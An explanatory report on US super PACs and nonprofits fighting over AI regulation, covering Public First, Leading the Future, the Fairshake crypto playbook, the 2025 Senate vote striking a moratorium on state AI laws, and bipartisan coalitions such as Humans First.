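# Pro-Regulation AI Political Groups in the United States and Their Bipartisan Coalitions

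## How money enters U.S. elections and what the AI groups are fighting over

Since 2025, a handful of American nonprofits and super PACs have raised money to elect politicians who favour binding rules on artificial intelligence and defeat those who resist them. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican congressman founded the largest of these pro-regulation groups, Public First, which runs a separate super PAC for each party. Newer groups such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly campaign against candidates backed by the AI industry or Republican leaders. The pro-regulation groups' main opponent is Leading the Future, an industry-backed network that wants lighter rules, or only federal ones.

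The sums are large for a single issue. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million up to 6 November 2026, including $44.4 million from groups on the pro-regulation side. AI companies and their leaders fund groups on both sides. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants stricter campaign finance law, reported in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI donors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Those donors include people at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose president is a main donor to Leading the Future. They also include Anthropic, a rival developer that has called for more regulation.

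### Super PACs, nonprofits and the ban on coordination

A donor can give about $7,000 directly to a candidate, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, but can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC. A super PAC may not give money to candidates or parties. It spends the money itself, mostly on advertising, and must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

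Super PACs date from two court rulings in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on messages calling for a candidate's election or defeat. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court held that the government could not cap contributions to committees that do only this kind of spending. The FEC then worked out the details in advisory opinions, which answered groups' questions about what they were now allowed to do.

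Super PACs make independent expenditures. The FEC defines these as spending on messages that openly urge people to elect or defeat a "clearly identified candidate" and that are not coordinated with any candidate or party. The agency's guidance, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, forbids spending "in concert or cooperation with, or at the request or suggestion of" a candidate, a campaign or a party. An advertisement that praises a bill and asks viewers to call their senator is not an independent expenditure.

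In practice, the coordination ban mostly covers private discussions of strategy and timing. A super PAC may still publicly announce whom it intends to defeat, and candidates may use that information. The FEC has also loosened the ban. Candidates may now coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing, in which workers go door to door asking for votes, according to Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025).

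The other common vehicle is the 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code. It can lobby, advertise on issues and do some election work, and it generally does not have to disclose its donors to the public. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the public usually cannot trace the money further. This is the most common route for dark money. The Brennan Center, a law institute that favours tighter rules, points out that the Court also held in *Citizens United*, by eight votes to one, that the government can require political spenders to name their donors. Congress has not passed a law that would require this of all political spenders.

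Money of either kind has the most effect in primaries, especially in safe seats. Where one party is sure to win in November, its primary in effect chooses the member of Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries, the candidates share a party label, and many voters have never heard of any of them. The blogger danieleth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the first money in a primary is the most useful because it buys name recognition, while later money has to persuade people who already know the candidates. In 2024, crypto donors spent $2 million against one Democratic incumbent, Jamaal Bowman of New York, and $1.4 million against another, Cori Bush of Missouri. Both lost their primaries, though pro-Israel groups had also spent heavily against them. In that autumn's general election, crypto donors spent $40 million on a single Senate seat in Ohio.

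### The Fairshake model

Those crypto donors worked through Fairshake, a super PAC network funded mainly by the exchange Coinbase, the blockchain company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in the 2024 cycle, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*. Moore (2026), in *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*, reported a slightly higher total and called it a record for any industry-funded group.

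Fairshake passed money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats, which let it spend in either party's primary under a name that suited the party. Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) reported that Fairshake's advertisements almost never mentioned crypto. Its first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who had voted against the crypto industry's bills and was running for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent about $10 million against her. According to the technology critic Molly White, one advertisement attacked Porter over three campaign contributions totaling $5,400.

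The $10 million spent telling Californians about $5,400 was aimed at an audience elsewhere. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes a former Coinbase employee's explanation to the *New Yorker*: "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection."

The strategy relies on the fact that few people choose a candidate based on crypto regulation. Legislators can therefore take either side without gaining or losing many votes, and the industry doesn't need to change voters' minds about crypto. It only has to make opposing the industry politically risky. It picks a prominent critic and spends heavily on attacking that person over whatever issue hurts them most. When the critic loses, other politicians notice, and the industry publicizes how much money it has left.

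A reserve of $100 million would pay for ten more campaigns as expensive as the Porter campaign, in a Congress of 535 members. Most members are never in danger, but those who stand out are, and nobody can tell in advance how much standing out is too much. Leading the fight for a bill might end a legislator's career, while keeping quiet carries almost no risk. If most members reason this way, a few defeats are enough to keep hundreds of them quiet, and the reserve is still available for the next election.

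Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen summarized Fairshake's message to lawmakers as "Support us and we'll stay out of your race." The best evidence that the threat of spending works even when no money is spent comes from Nevada's 2024 Senate race. Fairshake stayed out, yet both candidates added pro-crypto language to the issue pages of their websites. A person familiar with the network told Bloomberg that its backers counted this as a success.

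The evidence that Fairshake's money decided elections is thinner. Porter finished third, but Astral Codex Ten concedes that nobody can prove she would have done better without the attacks. In Ohio the network spent $40.13 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno beat Senator Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the banking committee. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* quotes Tim Scott, the Republican who now chairs the committee, telling a crypto conference that the industry "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate". But Donald Trump carried Ohio on the same day. Deterrence, however, depends less on what caused a defeat than on what other politicians believe caused it, and Scott evidently credited the industry. In the summer of 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens that hold a fixed value against the dollar), which Quartz described as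 the crypto sector's biggest victory.

Danieleth, who sides with the pro-regulation groups, gives several reasons to doubt that the method carries over to AI. Polls show that most Americans in both parties are wary of AI and want more regulation, so a politician who gives way to the industry may lose votes. Each large advertising campaign also makes AI a more prominent issue, which increases that risk. And legislators who fear the industry can now expect help from a rival fund if it attacks them. That last idea was already behind the appeals for a counterweight in autumn 2025, when Astral Codex Ten urged readers to give early to one likely target, partly so that other politicians would see that support existed.

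The pro-regulation groups can threaten candidates as well as offer them protection. In an interview for Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White expected that whichever side won its contests would use the victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025. Its initial backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The two consultants who run it are Zac Moffatt, who founded the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, who was once press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer.

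The AI network resembles Fairshake partly because some of the same people are involved in both. Vlasto had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023, as Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* the day after the launch. White has since identified a second link in Chris Lehane, a political consultant who helped set up Fairshake and is now an OpenAI executive. She counts him among the people behind the AI network. Conway's name on the donor list is more surprising, because a year earlier he had broken with Fairshake in an angry email over its spending against Brown, whose seat the Democrats badly needed. A fund that supports both parties will eventually hurt a party that some of its donors care about. Conway's return suggests that a donor's commitment to an industry's interests can survive such a dispute.

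The group's press release, reproduced as Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), said federal and state super PACs would support friendly candidates and oppose others in primaries and general elections, while 501(c)(4) nonprofits would develop policy and publish scorecards on legislators. Work would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The federal side soon adopted Fairshake's structure, with one super PAC, Think Big, for Democratic contests and another, American Mission, for Republican ones. A nonprofit, Build American AI, handles issue advertising, and in November 2025 it launched a $10 million campaign for what its director called "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

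At its launch, the network announced more than $100 million in commitments. FEC filings showed $50.8 million raised by the end of the year, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network announced a total of over $140 million in April 2026, but two months later Michigan Public put the amount raised at just over $75 million. Unpaid pledges may explain part of the gap, as may gifts to the nonprofit, which need not appear in FEC filings. Because the network's strategy relies on opponents fearing its reserves, announcing money can have some of the same effect as having it, at least until someone checks. By October 2026, Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety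 PACs gain ground* (2026) reported a quarter with no new donations.

The network's spending also drew a complaint to the FEC in May 2026. Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big and American Mission had routed payments through shell companies to conceal what they were buying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026), which the public cannot learn from the names of a super PAC's donors.

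### State rules, federal rules and preemption

Congress has passed no general law on AI, but by Moore's count, 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025, on subjects from deepfake videos to chatbots. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of powerful models to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

The industry's main demand is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The term covers very different proposals. Congress could cancel state AI laws without replacing them, or replace them with a federal standard that no state may exceed. It could also set a national minimum standard and let states require more, as it does with the minimum wage, in which case most existing state laws would survive. In 2025 the Senate removed a preemption provision from a larger bill, and the Trump administration has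 continued to press for a national framework.

Neither camp describes itself as opposed to regulation, including federal regulation. Leading the Future says it accepts "sensible guardrails", a phrase quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025), and in May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", so it could accept a federal law that preempts state laws if its safeguards were strong enough.

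Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, concludes that the real contest is over who writes the rules. That seems about half right. The venue matters so much because state legislatures have been passing laws and Congress has not, so a decision to move all AI rulemaking to Washington is, for now, also a decision about what the rules contain.

There is also disagreement about how much a law should require. A disclosure law like the RAISE Act makes a developer describe its precautions and report accidents, but does not restrict what it releases. Under mandatory testing, a developer could release a model only if it passed. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, wants frontier companies to show that a model meets safety standards before the public can use it, according to Quartz. Testing could delay a product for months, while a developer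 can comply with a disclosure law by writing documents. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a pass.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow down all AI companies, because they sell the same model in every state. Leading the Future's backers add that heavy regulation protects the largest firms, which can best afford to comply. Vlasto told Axios that the network's candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs (*Scoop*, 2026). CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* quotes Collin McCune, who heads government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that "this is also a race with China" and that with the wrong policies the United States would risk "ceding the future of AI".

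The pro-regulation groups argue that AI is dangerous and that Congress has failed to act. Public First's Republican founder, Chris Stewart, asks for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". His Democratic partner, Brad Carson, speaks of "guarding against risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". Their side's argument against preemption, which the progressive outlet Courier Newsroom attributes to critics of the idea, is that state laws are the only working backstop while Congress fails to act, and that removing them would leave people with no protection.

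Much of this dispute depends on whether Congress would follow preemption with a serious standard. If it would, the camps are arguing about how strong one national law should be, and the complaint about 50 sets of rules has real force. If it would not, preemption amounts to deregulation, whatever its supporters intend. State laws are also the pro-regulation side's best bargaining chip, because companies that dislike them have a reason to accept a federal standard in exchange for preemption. The groups therefore have reason to defend even state laws they might have drafted differently.

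The record so far favours the pessimists. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Michigan Public in June 2026 that "little energy" was going into writing federal standards before the midterms. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party holds. A federal AI law will therefore need support from both parties, so a group that wants to shape or stop one needs allies in both.

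## The left–right alliance against a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Less than six weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Its opponents included Democratic senators, trade unions, most Republican governors and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, who now hosts a right-wing podcast. Brad Carson, who had founded one of the nonprofits that worked against the ban, later started Public First with Chris Stewart.

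### From the House to the Senate floor

The ban began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which published its part of the budget bill on 11 May and approved it three days later, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The text barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. The last term is broad enough to cover software that ranks job applicants.

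Lawyers and analysts disagreed about how much state law would survive. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* pointed to an exception for rules that treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike, so a general law against deceptive practices could still apply to AI companies. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the ban would block even lawsuits over deaths.

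Few people noticed the clause until the House had passed it. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she would have voted no had she known about the clause.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a plain ban on state laws would probably have violated it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose access to broadband subsidies.

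The two sides never agreed on how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the revised text still put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that the Senate's adviser on procedure had cleared the condition only for a separate $500 million. If the money were shared equally among 50 states, few could have refused $840 million each from the larger sum, but California or New York could easily have turned down $10 million each from the smaller one.

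Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so with every Democrat against the ban, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, four Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had opposed it loudly from the start. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz tried to win Blackburn's support. Their compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. It was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the Nashville music industry had backed to stop AI tools from copying singers.

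Critics said that even an exempted law would fall if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). A company could have argued in court that a child-safety law did this. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected so many lawsuits that the result would be a new patchwork of state rules.

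The deal lasted less than a day. Woolf reports that Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language" and that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on privacy and deepfakes. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she told the Senate. Both accounts may be true, since the drafting gave her a respectable reason to leave a deal that was already losing her support on the right. Cruz blamed "outside interests", including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors.

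The vote came after four in the morning on 1 July, on an amendment introduced by Blackburn and Cantwell. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The tally exaggerates the opposition, because the ban was going to lose once Blackburn stopped supporting it, and senators who had been ready to accept it had little reason to say so on the record. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, observed that the ban had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. The budget bill then passed 51–50 on the vice president's casting vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Such a narrow margin gave a few dissenters considerable leverage.

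It was still a heavy defeat for the industry. The ban had been the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the vote.

### What the opponents objected to

Many of the Republicans who fought the ban were defending their own powers. Seventeen governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy". Sanders had signed three AI-related laws that year, covering intellectual property, the use of people's images, and child sexual abuse material, according to her office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. Forty state attorneys general also objected, as did 260 state legislators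 (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent), according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. All of them would have lost authority under the ban whatever they thought of AI, so their signatures are weak evidence that they wanted strict rules. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who led opposition in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted the state to remain a "light touch regulation state".

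Paxton's main concern was children. Texas had just passed protections for them, and its legislature would not meet again for two years. Bereaved parents made the same case to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, has sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. She called the ban "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

Bannon and Greene belong to the populist wing of Trump's movement, which distrusts the technology investors who joined it later. Their complaints were partly about jobs. Republican dissenters also raised concerns about deepfakes and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Some religious conservatives objected to the technology's aims. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind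 was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" a person could attempt. A group of Christian ministers took a milder position, writing to the White House that May to ask for AI progress to accelerate "responsibly".

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank close to the Republican mainstream, objected that the ban would override state efforts to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses" with no federal safeguards in their place. Progressives could have made the same objection, but they gave different examples. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights worried about automated systems that deny people health care, and the Center for Democracy and Technology about how AI in hiring and schools affects disabled people.

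The coalition won with arguments about children, consumer protection and federalism. Many of the nonprofits involved worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but that concern hardly featured in the public case. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* collected statements from governors, attorneys general, Heritage, civil rights groups and others, and none of the ten mentions the risk of catastrophe.

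### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. On the 17th, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as too important to fail. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for "one Federal Standard". A day later, a draft executive order leaked. It would have set up a federal task force "to challenge State AI laws", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

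The alliance formed again within days. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had not signed the summer letter, called the defence-bill plan "an insult to voters". Bannon complained on his podcast that people seeking a licence to do nails on Capitol Hill face more regulation than the AI companies. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reported that the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey called preemption a giveaway to Big Tech. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general followed with a letter, including those of Republican states such as Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah (NAAG's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*).

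The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank concerned with marriage and children, polled adults with the polling firm YouGov and found that they opposed preemption by three to one. The institute was a party to the dispute, and few respondents can have had a settled view of preemption before being asked. Michael Toscano, a senior fellow at the institute, told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it, the investor David Sacks, represented Big Tech.

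A defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats could block this one without any Republican votes, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii promised that they would. In July, by contrast, Cantwell had needed Blackburn to reach a majority. The Republican objectors still made it harder for their leaders to present the plan as a party cause. Preemption stayed out of the bill.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. The order cannot repeal those laws, but it can direct federal lawyers to sue states and agencies to pressure them, and states can contest both in court. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* says the White House revised the order after Trump's supporters complained. If so, the supporters softened an order they could not stop. The coalition could block a bill in Congress because it had votes there, but it had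 no comparable influence over the president.

### The nonprofits between the two camps

Much of the contact between Bannon's camp and Markey's ran through small advocacy groups that describe themselves as bipartisan.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Carson founded, lobbies for AI safeguards and had Republican sources early. Its spokesman Chris MacKenzie recalled that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was among the first lawmakers to want the ban removed entirely. In June 2025, ARI analyst Haykel (2025) reviewed enacted state laws in five areas, from children's online safety to governments' own use of AI, in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* and assessed whether the ban would void each one, so legislators could see which of their states' laws were at risk. Encode, which began as a student group in 2020, campaigns for similar safeguards in state capitals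 and in Washington.

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, was an organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He can speak to activists who would not talk to a Democrat.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does technical and policy research and lobbies through a 501(c)(4) arm, the CAIS Action Fund. Such groups don't have to name their donors, so their money is easiest to trace through the funders. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook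 co-founder who has also invested in Anthropic. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also its primary funder.

Critics on the right see these grants as proof that the bipartisanship is bought. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years and had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". That total covers left-of-centre causes and grantmaking in general, so it does not measure spending on AI policy. Still, groups with a narrow donor base have to explain why they speak for a broad public. CAIS has tried to distance itself from effective altruism, and wrote on X that the less influence the movement has on AI safety, "the better".

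The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on the risk that AI could destroy humanity, tried to get the two camps to agree on something positive. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, invited figures from left and right to a private meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The teachers' union president Randi Weingarten could not attend but helped draft the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration, and told The Verge that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks". According to Attack of the Fanboy, the signatories include Weingarten, Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Barack Obama. The declaration calls for "No AI Monopolies" and "Shared Prosperity". The demand for shared prosperity doesn't commit signatories to any particular tax or regulator, so people who disagree about those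 can still sign it.

### Humans First

Humans First began as an attempt to turn this elite agreement into a popular movement. In 2025, Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, the two leaders of CAIS, and says they began discussing the idea that summer. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in California in January 2026. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, whom Steinhauser had recommended, led its right wing.

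Kremer is a Tea Party veteran who co-founded Women for Trump. She also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Her record would put off many Democrats, but it was useful to a group that wanted to reach Trump's supporters, because it made her hard to accuse of disloyalty to him.

The group went public in March 2026 with town halls, including four in Florida in the first week, according to Spitfire News. Its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors. About 75 people, including Trump supporters and environmentalists, came to a church in Manhattan to hear Allen's and McCoy's colleagues explain it. During the talk, Sacks shared an article on X that described Humans First as an effective altruist front, and the post drew more than 21 million views, according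 to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

The joint venture ended a month later. Humans First became a conservative group with Kremer as its chair, and the left wing was to become a separate organization. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint group had been a good idea on paper but "just wasn't going to work". She said that left and right use different language and that activists will not follow leaders they distrust. Transformer attributes the split more to attacks from Sacks and others, some of whom Trump listens to. McCoy and Allen both left during the separation. Allen had wanted the group to stay outside party politics.

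CAIS gave Humans First a start-up loan, which the group had not repaid by August 2026. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. The Examiner wrote that the group's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, but the documented grants went to CAIS, and the latest of them predates Humans First by about two years. Kremer says the group has taken nothing from Moskovitz. CAIS, a research nonprofit with effective altruist donors, created and financed a group that now presents itself as grassroots and conservative, and whether that description is accurate depends on whether its supporters take part for their own reasons.

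At a protest against a data centre in New Jersey in July 2026, most of the roughly 30 demonstrators knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Local residents had already been fighting the project. The demonstrators' presence partly answers the charge, but it is weak evidence of a conservative movement, because they had come to oppose a data centre in their town.

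Dropping the left did not satisfy the group's critics either. By August, conservative outlets were disowning it and accusing it of being a front for the left, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Kremer responded with a bus tour through midterm states to oppose data centres. She sits on the Republican National Committee, and Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, judged that the tour would make close races harder for Republican candidates.

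Humans in Control, a separate group founded in January 2026, is still trying to organize across party lines. It is recruiting volunteers in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, and it hopes for an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from founders or top executives.

### From blocking a clause to writing a law

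The allies could oppose the ban together as long as each preferred the existing state laws to nothing. To support a federal law, they would have to agree on what it should contain, and their seemingly complementary reasons for opposing the ban would start to conflict. Warren and Markey want protection against algorithmic discrimination and the environmental effects of data centres. Cruz calls such rules "woke AI", and many of the Republicans who defeated his ban would probably agree. The governors want room for their own laws, which any national standard, strong or weak, might take away.

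Privacy law is a discouraging precedent. States passed their own rules while Congress did nothing, Republicans in Congress asked for preemption, and disagreement over it sank the recent federal bills, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MacKenzie of ARI prefers to cite the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, which passed with broad bipartisan support and Melania Trump's endorsement. That law covers one specific harm that almost nobody defends and does not address the larger argument about AI companies.

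The overlap includes at least one demanding policy. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. That goes well beyond the disclosure rules in most state laws and resembles what Alex Bores, a Democrat, wants. The same week, FLI published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). FLI supports such testing, and people tend to say yes when asked about safety checks in the abstract. Trump eventually signed a weaker order, which Kremer still claimed as a win.

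Even the people who worry most about catastrophe disagree about whether they should want this coalition. The commentator Anton Leicht argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that a movement built on everyone's grievances will drop the extreme risks first, because data centres and child safety draw larger crowds. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever has organized. Humans First's later work supports both arguments. The group brought frontier testing to the president's attention, then spent the summer and autumn on data centres.

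The camps are closer on preemption than their campaigns suggest. Carson told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026) that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Scalise said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's AI commission in the House, described the existing agreement narrowly, as "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

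## Public First: one nonprofit with a super PAC for each party

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart announced Public First in late November 2025, while House Republican leaders were still trying to add preemption to the defence bill. Opponents of preemption had votes in Congress but no election fund to match the industry's. Leading the Future had already chosen its first target, Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act.

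AI safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors with loose ties to effective altruism had been discussing a response for some time, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*, which summarized the *New York Times* report on the launch. The organizers reportedly joked about calling the network "z16a", after Andreessen Horowitz's nickname, a16z. They planned to raise about $50 million, and Carson told the *Times* he eventually wanted to match their opponents' $100 million.

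Carson served two terms in the House as a Democrat from Oklahoma, later worked at the Defense Department, and now also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Stewart is a former Republican congressman from Utah. A month before the launch, he became chair of a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). He could therefore speak to Republicans as a supporter of Trump, even though Trump wanted to override state AI laws.

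The two founders gave somewhat different reasons for starting the network. Carson cited polls showing "overwhelming voter support for guardrails", as quoted in Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. The launch statement also accused the industry's donors of trying to buy their way out of regulation. Stewart said that government had failed to regulate earlier technologies in time and that the country must not "make the same missteps" with AI, in a press release that Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* reproduced in part. He also insisted that the issue was not partisan.

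### How the four organizations fit together

The founders first announced a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party. A third super PAC, for donors who want to support both, registered on 12 December 2025, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's site.

| Organization | Legal form | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Promotes the policy agenda, runs issue advertising and gives money to the super PACs |
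| Public First PAC | Super PAC, bipartisan | Collects donations and passes money to the two party committees |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC, led by Carson | Spends on Democratic candidates |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC, led by Stewart | Spends on Republican candidates |

The bipartisan super PAC does no campaigning of its own. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed that it had made no independent expenditures as of 2 December 2026, although it had raised $4.91 million by the end of September. Axios reported that it sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values in the first quarter of 2026.

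Public First Action can also advertise under its own name. The FEC's record *Public First Action Inc* lists the nonprofit as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election but need not ask anyone to vote for or against that person. The distinction between policy and election work affects how the group can spend its money, because Anthropic, its largest known donor, gave on condition that none of its donation would go towards influencing elections.

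Having a committee for each party lets the network tell Democrats things that would alienate Republicans. In the Manhattan primary, the narrator of a Jobs and Democracy ad said "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat" and accused them of propping up raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). At about the same time, Defending Our Values was supporting two military veterans in Republican primaries in Texas. Federal law requires an election ad to name the committee that paid for it. If both committees had been named Public First, a Texas rival could have shown Republican voters the New York ad.

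The separation also gives each party's candidates and consultants someone familiar to deal with. A Republican member of Congress who accepts that AI needs rules may still not want help from a committee run by a Democrat, but Stewart can offer that help through a committee run by a Republican.

The arrangement benefits donors less. Donors who dislike one party can give only to the other party's committee, but both committees also receive money from the nonprofit and the bipartisan super PAC, which support both parties. According to Axios, early donors to Defending Our Values included employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe, who gave between $1,000 and $100,000 each. Some may have been committed Republicans, but these donations are little evidence that the separate committee had attracted a new group of conservative donors.

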